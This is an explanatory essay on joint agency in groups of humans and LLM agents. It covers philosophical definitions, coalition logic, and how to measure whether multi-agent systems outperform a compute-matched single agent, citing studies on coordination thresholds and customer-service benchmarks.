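# Joint agency in groups of humans and AI agents: how to recognise it, explain it and judge whether it can last

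## What joint agency means and where the question arises

Joint agency is the capacity of agents acting together to influence circumstances that none of them could influence alone. An orchestra, for example, can perform a symphony that no single player could. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied joint agency in people. It now matters in software too, because developers link AI programs to divide a task, share results and correct each other's work. Such a group usually costs more to run than a single program, and whether it can also do more is unsettled. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists among the field's open questions whether cooperation gives rise to capabilities that isolated agents lack.

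### Agents, LLM agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what it observes. Some definitions in the AI literature are wider and some are narrower. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting upon it, which includes a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) reserved the word "agentic" for systems that keep contributing to a goal over a long period without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree across seven capacities, including having goals, planning, learning from results and working without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room ranks low on this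 scale but is still an agent.

An agent need not have mental states like a person's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a robot that crosses a room and does complicated work there without any humanlike beliefs about the room. We can therefore ask what four programs can do together without first settling whether any of them thinks.

On its own, a large language model (LLM) only produces text in reply to a prompt. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the task's progress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code a harness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the result as a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries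 it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. If a search returns nothing, the agent can then try different words or another source.

At each step the model can use only the text that fits in its context window. The harness can save notes to a file and bring them back later, so an agent can work through far more material than the window holds at once.

Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with two or more agents that can affect what one another do or know. The agents may be linked by messages, calls from one program to another or a shared folder they can write to. Several running copies of the same agent count as several agents, because each has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity.

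Suppose a city's education office asks four LLM agents for a report on flood risk at its forty schools. One is the coordinator, the member (human or AI) that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Two are workers, and the fourth is a checker. The coordinator assigns the building surveys to the first worker and the insurance claims to the second. The second worker notices that the insurer changed its numbering of schools some years ago and works out which old numbers belong to which buildings. The coordinator merges the workers' notes into a draft. The checker compares the draft with the original documents and reports that a flood listed at a primary school comes from a claim by the nursery next door. The second worker rereads its files, corrects the entry and finds two more errors with the same cause. The coordinator issues the revised report, and the office moves three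 classes out of basement rooms before winter.

### The working definition, part by part

Joint agency requires several agents, so at least two members of the group must select and adjust their own actions. A search tool that a worker uses does not count as a member, but a person can, and in many groups people are the most important members.

The agents must also act together. In the textbook chapter *Distributed Problem Solving and Planning*, Durfee says that a group needs both coherence, meaning that its members want to work together, and competence at doing so. Philosophers explain acting together in people by a shared intention, but they disagree about what a shared intention is. With software, an assessor can start from the logs, which show that the checker's message changed what the second worker did next and that the second worker's correction changed the report.

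Joint agency also requires an effect in the world, such as moving three classes out of basement rooms or repairing a program. Two hundred messages that end in agreement are not yet an effect.

The last part, that the effect lies beyond any one member, is the hardest to establish. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Ray, who cannot lift a couch by himself but can with Joe's help. In the same passage, Joe may be perfect at making a basket when he plays alone but do worse when Ray defends. Agents who act at the same time can get in each other's way, so the fact that a developer has connected several of them is not evidence that they can do more together than any one of them could alone.

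AI researchers have worked with a similar idea since well before language models. *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, by Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, describes a field that studies how loosely coupled problem solvers can work together on problems "beyond their individual capabilities". Durfee's textbook chapter also allows a weaker case, in which an agent could do the task alone but does it more quickly, completely, precisely or certainly with others. Almost any division of labour fits this weaker reading, because it saves some time. Including the deadline and the standard of quality in the effect brings the two readings together. A single agent can probably produce a report on forty schools, but it may be unable to produce one by Friday with every statement checked against its source. The assessor has to fix these terms before seeing any results, because a deadline chosen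 afterwards can make any group pass.

A fair test of what one agent can do alone gives it the same information, tools and computing budget as the group (the matched baseline). If one agent with both sets of documents and four times its usual budget writes an equally good report by Friday, then the flood group divided the work sensibly but had no joint agency with respect to that report. Since joint agency is a capacity, one success is weak evidence for it. Reid and colleagues note that LLM agents can be capable of a task but fail to do it consistently across repeated trials, and there is no reason to expect a group of them to be more consistent.

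### Bandura's three kinds of agency

The working definition derives from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who complained that research on human agency had dealt almost exclusively with individuals. To be an agent, Bandura (2018) wrote in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, is "to intentionally produce certain effects by one's actions", and people do this in three ways. They exercise individual agency over what they can control themselves. They exercise proxy agency when they get others, who have the resources, knowledge or means, to act on their behalf. They exercise collective agency when they pool their knowledge, skills and resources and act together, because they can achieve many of the things they want only that way. A mother worried about a flooding school can buy her son rubber boots, press her councillor to have the drain repaired, or dig a new ditch with other parents.

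The working definition of joint agency keeps only the part of Bandura's collective agency that concerns effects. Bandura's agents are people who look ahead, hold themselves to standards and reflect on their own abilities. In *Social cognitive theory*, an earlier article, collective agency operates through shared beliefs of efficacy, meaning the members' conviction that together they can succeed. Requiring this conviction of software would either rule out AI groups before anyone had measured anything or start an argument about what programs believe. But Bandura also used belief in one's own efficacy to explain why people persevere when things go badly, so without it the persistence of an AI group needs some other explanation.

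Some of these terms have also changed in AI research. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2023) uses Bandura's division to study how a person and a model might design a chair together. It calls the third kind "shared" agency, which is a harmless change, but it describes proxy agency as acting on behalf of someone else. For Bandura, proxy agency belongs to the party who gets someone else to act, so the education office exercises it when its four agents work for it, and the agents do not.

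### Three things that resemble joint agency

Many agents can work side by side without acting together. The office could have run forty agents, one for each school, with none of them seeing another's work. Forty separate assessments by noon may well be more than one agent could deliver, so the output would count as an effect beyond any one member. But no agent's findings would have altered what another agent did, so the agents would have lacked the coupling that, for Reid and colleagues, makes a multi-agent system different from several agents run separately.

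One agent can also use another as a tool. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent passes a query to a specialist in a single hand-off, often with only one agent active at any time. This is closer to looking something up than to working together. But an agent that takes orders is not necessarily a tool. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and automated laboratories, notes that agents can have local agency even when tasks are allocated centrally. In the flood group, the coordinator gave the second worker its assignment, but the worker solved the numbering problem on its own. A rough test is to replace the worker with a fixed search routine. If the report is just as good, the worker was functioning as a tool.

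The third neighbouring concept is the collective agent, a group that can be described as a single agent with its own goal. Corporations are the standard case. Chai and Railton point out that a corporation can outlive all its members, hold property that belongs to none of them and pay a fine as a unit. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) summarises the view of the philosophers List and Pettit, who count a group as an agent when it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both, even if its members share no beliefs or desires. A group can be a collective agent and also have joint agency. *Physical AI*, for example, describes how a laboratory may be one agent as a whole and a multi-agent organisation inside. But neither implies the other. Five strangers who lift a car off a cyclist have joint agency for about ten seconds, but it would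 be odd to say that the group had become an agent itself.

Some philosophers reject collective agents altogether. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) cites Lewis's objection, made shortly after the Second World War, that only individuals act and are responsible for their actions, and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for a sum of individual acts. This objection does not rule out joint agency, because someone who agrees with Lewis can still accept that five people lifted a car that one person could not have lifted.

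### Groups with a coordinator and groups without one

In the flood group, one member made the plan and every result passed through that member. Distributed joint agency is joint agency in which no single member plans, directs or holds all the information for the rest. The office could make the group distributed by removing the coordinator and giving the other three agents a shared file that lists the schools. Each worker would take an open entry, write down what it found and mark what it still needed. The checker would post its objections in the same file, and whichever worker had the relevant documents would answer them.

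The coordinator kept track of who needed what, so without it the members have to know this themselves. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) argues that an agent in a joint plan should know which agents supply its inputs and which depend on its output. Current systems often fall short, according to the paper, because their agents exchange language but lack shared models of goals, resources and dependencies. But a coordinator also has weaknesses. Everything it combines has to pass through one context window, if it misunderstands the task, so do all the others, and the work stops if the coordinator does.

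Companies have so far built few groups of either sort. Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations ran many agents but rarely connected them by design. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent starts worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents that serve different employees also interact in unplanned ways, through the documents, calendars and code they all edit. These are impressions from a selection of firms in a fast-changing market, so they are a poor guide to how common such groups will be in a year. They suggest that most groups now in commercial use have a coordinator, and that companies have less experience with the distributed kind.

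### The questions for an assessor

Judging a particular group involves six questions. Their order matters because a wrong or missing answer to one makes the later answers unreliable.

1. **Which definition applies?** The flood group may have joint agency on a definition by effects and lack it on one that requires shared intention. The choice also settles what evidence is relevant.
2. **Is there a group gain?** This is the group's result minus the matched baseline. If it is zero or negative, there is no extra capacity to explain.
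3. **Where does the gain come from?** It might come from the checker, from the split between surveys and claims, or merely from the larger amount of computing that four agents use. These have very different implications for anyone who wants to build a second group.
4. **Is the group one agent?** A gain does not show this. The assessor needs separate evidence that the group as a whole pursues a goal and changes course when circumstances change.
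5. **What do the people contribute?** An official at the education office chose the documents and had the authority to move the classes. If she also rewrote half of the draft, the credit for the report shifts a good way towards her.
6. **Will it last?** The group may work for one report and fail by the tenth, after the office has replaced a worker or the insurer has changed its files again. For a distributed group the matter is harder still, since no coordinator is there to notice that a member has dropped out.

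## Deciding what counts as joint agency

Whether a group has joint agency depends partly on the definition used, and definitions differ even on ordinary cases. Most philosophers define acting together by what the participants intend. Some philosophers ask whether the group as a whole is an agent. Logicians who study games leave intentions aside and ask what the group can bring about.

### Definitions that look at intention

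The philosopher John Searle gave the standard example in 1990, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells it. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each of them runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second scene, the same people make the same movements as dancers performing a piece written for that park. The two scenes might look identical on film, but only the dancers are acting together. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what they intend. In both scenes each person intends to run to the shelter, but the dancers intend this only because each has a further intention, which he or she would put as "we are performing the piece".

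Searle called this a we-intention and held that it cannot be reduced to ordinary intentions plus beliefs about other people. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed such a reduction in 1988. On their account, a member has the right kind of intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success obtain, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle's counterexample was a business school whose graduates have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own selfish interests and expects the others to do likewise. The graduates seem to meet Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they compete with one another rather than act together. Searle argued that adding "in cooperation with the others" to the intention would not help, because the account is supposed to explain cooperation.

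The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports that most participants in the debate accept some version of both the Irreducibility Claim, that a we-intention cannot be reduced to ordinary individual intentions, and the Individual Ownership Thesis, that it belongs to an individual mind. In Searle's version, a person can have a we-intention even when nobody else is taking part. Suppose a woman is pushing a stalled car and thinks the man leaning on it is helping, when he is only stretching his calves before a run. She can have a we-intention to push the car, and she could have it even if she were hallucinating the man. One member's we-intention is therefore no evidence that there is a second member, and Searle did not explain how several people's intentions must fit together for them to share one.

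Michael Bratman did. He builds shared intention out of the ordinary intentions with which people plan their own week. Two people share an intention to paint a house when four conditions hold:

- Each intends that they paint the house, and not merely that he or she paints a part of it.
- Each intends to act in accordance with the other's intentions and plans, and because of them.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans mesh, so that both people can carry theirs out.
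- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Two people do not yet share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it green all over and the other plans to paint it purple. They also do not share one if both happen to buy green paint but neither would have given way if the colours had differed. They can, however, have different reasons for a shared intention. The encyclopedia's example is legislators from rival parties who pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. Allowing different reasons makes the account easier to apply to mixed groups, in which an analyst may want a promotion while a software agent has only received an instruction.

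Margaret Gilbert argues that people begin to act together when each openly expresses a readiness to be jointly committed with the others. From then on, nobody can drop the project, change it significantly or release a member from it unless everyone agrees. If two people are on a walk together and one leaves without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Some philosophers find it implausible that nobody may withdraw without the others' agreement. Abraham Roth has suggested a looser rule, under which any participant may revise the plan when circumstances change, and the others go along with the revision unless they think she has made a mistake.

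### Groups that are agents themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit start from the group rather than its members. They define agents of every kind by three features: states that represent the world, states that motivate, and a capacity to process both. The full definition in their book *Group Agency* (2011), quoted in Dai's *Beyond Personhood* (2024), adds that the processing must lead the agent to intervene when its environment fails to match what it requires. List and Pettit's simple example is a robot. The definition does not mention a body or a brain, so a court or a company can also satisfy it.

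List regards this as literally true of suitably organised groups, because social scientists cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Peter French had earlier explained how this works in a company, where the organisation chart and the rules for reaching decisions combine the intentions and acts of individual people into a decision of the company. A more recent proposal defines a collective agent in terms of cause and effect.

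A member of a group agent need not share the group's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Shared Agency* describes a physics student whose grant exists because the United States wants to win the space race. If the country is an agent, the student is part of it, but he is thinking about his career and his mortgage. Worker agents in an LLM system are often in a similar position. A worker told only to read some insurance claims doesn't know the purpose of the report the system is producing. Showing that a system behaves as one agent therefore doesn't establish that its members act together in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense.

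### What a group can force

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed coalition logic to analyse voting rules and other social procedures. In its basic model everyone chooses an action at the same moment, and the actions together determine the outcome. A group can force an outcome if it has a joint action that secures that outcome whatever the others do. In symbols, it can force an outcome from the set X if

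∃a ∀b: o(a, b) ∈ X

where a is a joint action of the group, b is any combination of actions by everyone outside it, and o(a, b) is the outcome. For joint agency the definition needs a further clause, that no member can force X alone.

Take a safe that opens only if two keys turn at the same moment. Ines holds one key and Karl holds the other.

| | Karl waits | Karl turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines waits** | shut | shut |
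| **Ines turns** | shut | open |

Neither Ines nor Karl can force the safe open alone, because the other may wait. But the pair has a joint action that opens it, and nobody else is there to interfere, so the pair passes the test. What a group can force always depends on what outsiders can do. If a guard could bolt the door, Ines and Karl would lose this ability, and only the three of them together would have it.

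Pauly uses a game of this form to show that individual abilities do not determine group ability. If a second safe has a jammed lock, it stays shut whatever anyone does. Each key holder alone has the same power over both safes, which is to make sure that the door stays shut, but the pair can open only the first. So an assessor could not work out what the group can do even from a complete record of what every member can do alone, and would have to test the group.

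Another of Pauly's results shows that the definition is easy to satisfy. Unless one player in a game is a dictator, who can force any possible outcome alone, the players can together force something that none of them could force alone. For example, two people approaching each other in a corridor can together make sure that they pass on the left, but neither can do so alone. Nearly every group can therefore do more than its members can alone, and saying so is informative only when the assessor names an outcome that somebody wants.

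Now suppose Ines and Karl are strangers who each received a key by post, and neither knows there is another key. The table is unchanged, so on Pauly's definition the pair can still force the safe open. But they have no plan and no contact, so the safe will probably stay shut for years. Joint agency requires that a group can do more than any member can alone, but that ability is not sufficient.

The strangers lack a way to coordinate, a problem Hawke examines in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*. Coalition logic tacitly assumes that the members of a group know who belongs to it, share its goal and can communicate. Hawke drops the assumption of communication and considers two generals in the hills above an enemy fortress. A simultaneous attack at any hour would guarantee victory, but the generals cannot exchange messages and have not agreed on a time, so each has to guess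 when the other will attack. They might win by luck, but they cannot enforce a victory.

Hawke therefore defines a stricter ability for two agents who share a goal but cannot communicate. Each may assume only that the other won't knowingly act in a way that defeats the goal. Ines and Karl have this ability if they both want the safe open, understand how it works and have only one moment at which to act. Waiting would guarantee failure, so each can expect the other to turn their key. They lack the ability if they can choose any minute of the day and both keys must turn in the same minute. The strangers lack it in both cases, since neither knows that the other exists.

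The working definition closes this gap by also requiring the members to act together, meaning that each adjusts its actions to those of the others in order to bring about the outcome. This condition is weaker than a shared intention as Bratman understands it, and it does not depend on whether the members are conscious.

The logic needs some further adjustments before it is applied to software. If a bystander joins Ines and Karl, the three of them can also make sure the safe opens, although the bystander contributes nothing. To exclude idle members, the assessor should check that no smaller group would have been enough. A new member can also make a group less capable. Pauly mentions a team of football-playing robots that can no longer win once a broken robot joins and keeps blocking the opponents' goal. This cannot happen in his formal model, because a coalition chooses its members' actions,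 but it can happen with LLM agents, which do not always do what the plan assigns to them.

The basic logic also covers only what a group can enforce in a single step, as *A Logic of Inability* (2026) notes. Pauly's thesis adds an operator for what a group can bring about at some later point, which better fits a task such as writing a report. The condition "whatever the others do" requires a guarantee that no group of LLM agents can give, so the assessor has to replace it with a success rate, such as nineteen runs in twenty.

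### Three cases

An analyst at a transport authority and an LLM agent are writing a report on bus fares, due on Friday. The agent collects the figures and drafts chapters. The analyst decides on the argument, corrects the drafts and signs the report. They meet the ability definition if neither alone could have delivered a signed report of the required quality by Friday. They also act together, because her corrections change what the agent drafts next and its findings change her argument.

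Bratman's definition is harder to apply to this pair. The agent keeps its plan in a file, rewrites it when the analyst drops a chapter, and asks her what to do when two instructions conflict. Outwardly, this is much of what meshing plans requires. But *Agentifying Agentic AI* points out that systems built on language models typically have no explicit representation of their internal states and no mechanism for commitment, so observers infer their intentions from their behaviour. The pair can meet Bratman's definition only if a stored plan that guides behaviour counts as an intention; otherwise, only the analyst has one.

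The pair does not meet Gilbert's conditions if the analyst uses the agent as people ordinarily use such systems. The agent may write that it will finish the second chapter tonight, but she can close the program without its agreement and owes it no explanation. On Searle's account, she may have a we-intention but the agent has none, since he denied that running a program is enough for a mind. The pair is a borderline case on List and Pettit's definition. The brief specifies what the report should be, the draft and its list of open points record its current state, and both members work to bring the draft closer to the brief. But most of this may be happening in the analyst's head, and if so, there is little reason to count the pair as a third agent besides her and the program.

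In the second case, fifty copies of one model are each asked whether a contract allows early termination. No copy sees another's answer, and a short program returns the majority answer. This arrangement does not meet any definition based on intention, because no copy has a plan or commitment that concerns the others. It also does not meet the requirement of acting together.

Pauly's definition gives different results here for the answer "yes" and for a correct answer. Any twenty-six copies can force a "yes", and no single copy can. But the office that asked wants a correct answer, and a copy cannot simply choose to be correct. Whether the majority is right more often than one copy given the group's total budget depends largely on whether the copies make the same mistakes, which we can't settle in advance by definition.

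One reason to count the fifty copies together as an agent is that they have a decision procedure. The philosopher Virginia Held considered this enough to distinguish a collective that can bear moral responsibility from a random crowd, but she was writing about people, who can already bear responsibility individually. On List and Pettit's definition, a single vote is not enough, because nothing happens afterwards if the answer is wrong. The copies would come much closer to being an agent if they voted every ten minutes on whether a greenhouse was too cold and the result switched the heating on, although majority votes on several connected questions can contradict one another.

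The third case is a wheat market. Together, the traders set a price and move grain to where people will pay for it, which none of them could do alone. If they all acted together, they could also force the price to double. They therefore pass Pauly's test easily, but they are no different from Searle's business-school graduates. Each responds to the others' bids for his own profit, not to supply the city with bread. Replacing the traders with trading programs would not change this verdict.

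Some philosophers would resist excluding the market. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Shared Agency* discusses people who cause severe environmental damage together, although none of them intends it and they are too loosely connected to intend anything as a group. If they do this jointly, which is disputed, then joint action does not require a shared aim, and the market might qualify too. For an assessor, it is more useful to compare the market with six traders who secretly agree to hold back their grain until the price has doubled. Unlike the other traders, these six act together, because they have a common plan and adjust their sales to carry it out.

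| Definition | Analyst and LLM agent | Fifty copies voting | Traders in a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle: each member has a we-intention | No; only the analyst can have one | No | No |
| Bratman: interlocking plans | Only if a stored plan counts as an intention | No | No |
| Gilbert: joint commitment | No, in ordinary use | No | No |
| List and Pettit: the group is an agent | Borderline | No for one vote; possibly if votes steer a continuing task | No |
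| Pauly's ability, if no member has it alone | Yes, if neither could deliver the report alone | Yes for fixing the result; untested for a correct answer | Yes |
| Ability plus acting together | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

### Whether an AI system can be a member

The verdicts in the first column assume that an LLM agent can be a member of a group, which several philosophers would deny. One objection comes from an older debate about companies, in which Manuel Velasquez argued that actions originate only in a corporation's members, never in the corporation itself. According to *A three-dimensional typology*, he later distinguished intrinsic intentions, which reside in a conscious mind, from as-if intentions, which we ascribe to a company by analogy with people or because the law treats it as though it had them. If LLM agents are not conscious, then by the same reasoning they have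 only as-if intentions, and so does a group of them.

List's reply is functionalist. He defines an agent by what its states do, not by what it is made of, so biological, social and electronic systems can all be agents. Dai shows how easily software fits this definition. A robot arm controlled by a model that handles images and text may be given the task of moving a bowl to the sink. The camera image and the model's internal activity represent how things are, the task specifies how they should be, and the arm moves the bowl.

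Velasquez and List are partly answering different questions. Velasquez asks where an intention resides, while List asks what we must assume to explain behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether a group can finish a report needs to answer only List's question, and even Velasquez accepts speaking of a group as if it had intentions. His objection matters more when something goes wrong and people want to know who is to blame.

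Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take living things as their standard and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. They require an agent to produce, or at least sustain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. What is good or bad for it must follow from its own need to keep going, and it must be the source of its interactions with the environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, sugar is good for it because the metabolism needs sugar, and it swims by itself. A language model, by contrast, depends on engineers for its existence, gets its goals from training and prompts, and does nothing until a prompt arrives. The argument concerns how these systems are organised, so better performance would not answer it.

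They concede that someone who defines the mind by its functions can comfortably call language models agents. They also concede that memory, planning and the other additions that turn a model into an LLM agent make it depend less on the latest prompt, so the third condition counts less against LLM agents than against bare models.

The remaining conditions concern self-maintenance and the origin of goals. Employees, like the model, work towards goals that someone else has set, but Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a person's tasks belong to a network of interests that ultimately preserves her identity, and nothing comparable is at stake for the model. This difference may affect how long a group persists when nobody is prompting it. It does not exclude the model from the working definition of an agent, which does not depend on where a goal came from.

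If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, the bus-fare report is the work of one agent, the analyst, using an unusual instrument. They call such cases "midtended" agency because the system comes closer to producing a person's intentions than any earlier tool did. The system would extend the analyst's agency by letting her do more than she could without it, but the two would not have joint agency.

Another objection is that the program may be useful but cannot be a partner. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney describe a playwright and an actor who create a play together. Each knows what they are doing and knows that the other knows it too. If the playwright replaces the actor with an AI tool that recites the lines, this mutual awareness disappears. Zhang and Varshney argue that the tool is not conscious and cannot recognise the playwright as a fellow subject, however well it models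 his mental states.

But this kind of mutual awareness is a demanding condition, and some accounts of joint action require much less of some participants. Zhang and Varshney themselves draw on the philosopher Laurence, who holds that only some suitably placed members need to know what the group is doing. Others may defer to them, as long as the group's activity explains what each of them does. On a ship in a storm, the captain knows the course, while a sailor hauls a rope without knowing the whole plan. Bratman's account faces a similar difficulty. Stephen Butterfill has argued that it cannot explain how very young children cooperate with other people before they understand much about other minds.

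An LLM agent could plausibly take the sailor's place. It follows the analyst's plan, asks when an instruction is unclear, and does work that makes sense only as part of the report. Zhang and Varshney reject this because they think only a conscious being can defer to someone. The disagreement is about whether deferring requires awareness or only the right behaviour. Laurence's conditions, as Zhang and Varshney list them, require awareness of the purpose only from the members who know the plan. If a group includes at least one such person, an AI system can reasonably be counted as a subordinate member. The case for joint agency is weaker in a group made up entirely of LLM agents, because it may have no member who knows the purpose in the required sense.

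### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Someone deciding whether to build, buy or keep a group should use the ability definition and also require that the members act together. They can determine from results and logs whether a group meets both conditions, which apply in the same way to people and programs.

Bratman's conditions are more useful for preventing a group from breaking down. If two agents keep rewriting the same chapter in different ways, their plans do not mesh, and the remedy is to have each agent record its plan where the other can read it and revise that plan when the two conflict. A developer can use the conditions as a checklist without deciding whether the agents truly intend anything.

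Gilbert's account suits questions about what people owe one another. If two agencies run a group together and one wants to withdraw its staff, what it owes the other depends on what they openly committed to. Joint persistent goals, an idea from earlier research on software agents, give programs a related duty to tell the other members before giving up. Searle's we-intention is the least practical definition for an assessor, because two groups can behave identically while only one has it. It matters mainly to someone who wants to know whether the people in a group experience their work as done together.

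List and Pettit's definition suits someone who deals with the group from outside and wants to predict what it will do as a unit, but it does not settle who is responsible. According to Dai, List and Pettit add three conditions for responsibility: the agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai argues that AI systems do not meet this standard and that, of the three conditions, control deserves the closest scrutiny.

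For legal questions, Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology* offers a finer classification. It divides agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. Three are conventional: the moral agency of an individual person, the legal agency of an individual person, and the legal agency of a non-human collective, of which the corporation is the main example. Three are contested, including the moral agency of nations and of corporations. The other two, the moral and legal agency of an individual non-human such as an AI system, are controversial.

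Groups that include both people and AI agents fit this scheme somewhat awkwardly. Fourie counts a collective as human only if all its members are human, so a committee of nine people and one LLM agent would be non-human. A company staffed entirely by LLM agents would be a conventional type of agent, although each of its members would be a controversial type, because the law gives a corporation its standing. Connecting several agents to a shared folder does not give them that standing. Fourie thinks that existing forms of human and corporate agency may be enough where we can trace an action to particular developers, executives or companies. We can do this for the bus-fare report, because the analyst signed it. Cases are harder when an AI system pursued a goal that nobody gave it and no person chose the action that caused the harm.

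## Measuring whether the group can do more than its members

Only an experiment can show whether a group of LLM agents can do more than its members. The usual mistake is to let the group use several times as much computation as the single agent it is compared with. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that this mistake explains many of the reported advantages of groups.

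### The procedure

1. Fix the outcome before any run: the set of tasks, what counts as success, the deadline, and how often the group has to succeed.
2. Run each member alone on some practice tasks to find the strongest. If the members are all copies of one model with the same tools, testing one of them is enough.
3. Give the strongest member all the information and tools that the group has, and a computing budget as large as the whole group's. Its score on the real tasks is the matched baseline.
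4. Run the group on the same tasks and subtract the baseline from its score.

In symbols, the group gain is

G = S(group) − maxᵢ S(i; I, T, C)

where S is the score, i stands for each member in turn, and I, T and C are the information, tools and computing budget of the whole group. The maximum is over scores at the full budget. A member that wins the practice round on a small budget may lose on a large one, so if two members come close, the assessor should give both of them the full budget.

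In an invented example, a single agent solves 62% of a set of tasks and five agents working together solve 74%. With five times its usual computing budget, to match the group's, the single agent solves 73%. The group gain is therefore 74 − 73 = 1 point. The other 11 points of the original 12-point difference came from extra computing, which the developer could have bought without building a group.

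A one-point difference is also too small to trust. If each system is tested on its own set of 200 tasks, chance alone could shift the difference by about 9 points either way. Reducing that to one point would take about 15,000 tasks per system. Testing both systems on the same tasks usually narrows the range, but seldom to one point.

The assessor also has to decide how to measure computing. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and agents read far more than they write. Yang and Shi (2026) found in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote in a pilot for a test of customer-service agents. If five agents all read the same conversation, its tokens are counted five times. Matching total tokens would mostly penalise the group for this rereading, while matching written tokens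 ignores it. Yang and Shi matched written tokens, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents, and reported the cost in dollars separately. Someone with a fixed budget would do better to match dollars.

A larger reasoning budget does not help a single agent that leaves most of it unused. Tran and Kiela found that the length of the visible reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the set limit. When they asked the single agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, the Gemini models mostly did better. Another way to use the budget is to have one model answer several times and keep its most common answer. This still counts as a single-agent baseline, because the copies of the model do not act together.

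### An experiment with 260 configurations

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far of single agents and groups. It covers 260 combinations of task, model and design, drawn from six benchmarks, three model families and five designs. One design is a single agent and the other four are groups. Agents in an independent group work separately. A centralised group has a coordinator, a decentralised group lets its members message each other directly, and a hybrid group has both features. The researchers kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same, but according to Yang and Shi the budgets matched only on average, at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and the centralised group took 27.7 turns where the single agent took 7.2.

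The groups gained most on tasks that divide into separate parts. But across the benchmarks, a single agent's performance on a task was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. Groups tended to improve results where the single agent was weak and worsen them where it was already strong, possibly because a strong agent leaves few mistakes for the others to correct, while coordination still takes as much effort.

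The turning point, which Kim and colleagues call the capability-saturation threshold, lies near a single-agent score of 45%. They derived it from a regression, a formula fitted to the data that predicts a system's score from several of its properties. As Yang and Shi restate it, the part that concerns the number of agents is

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when b = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, slightly above the average, and converting this back into a percentage gives about 45%.

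The regression predicts scores only roughly. It explains about 37% of the variation in scores on data held back from the fitting, although it picks the best design in 87% of held-out configurations. Configurations that share a benchmark or a model are not fully independent evidence, and Yang and Shi point out that after a correction for this, the second term, which the threshold depends on, is no longer statistically reliable. Another effect, which links the spread of errors through a group to the single-agent score, remains reliable after the correction. Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

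They also report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of validation configurations, or 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, both test software work. The threshold predicted only whether the group would do better or worse than the single agent, not by how much. The group was scored by the best of its four designs, which gave it four chances to do well by luck. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so the individual results were uncertain by about 20 points. When Yang and Shi simulated a validation of this size, only 4% of runs reached 15 correct predictions, even though the simulated data included a real decline in the gain. The 94% is therefore a shaky estimate of how often the threshold would predict correctly on new tasks.

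### Testing the threshold on customer service

Yang and Shi tested whether the rule also holds for agents that serve customers. They used τ²-bench, which simulates the customer service of an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customer. They compared a single agent that did everything itself with a group of three: a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that had sole access to the tools, and an agent that advised on company policy. All three ran on the same model as the single agent. In each conversation, the group could write up to four times the number of tokens that was enough for the single agent in three quarters of its conversations, so the limit gave the group an advantage.

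The group still lost to the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed Yang and Shi's basic technical checks, and it tied in the other. Averaged over 12 of the combinations, the group scored 28 points lower. In two combinations the single agent scored clearly below 45%, the range where a group should help according to the rule, but the group lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the group tied in one of these two, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent usually did, and remained 10 points behind in the other.

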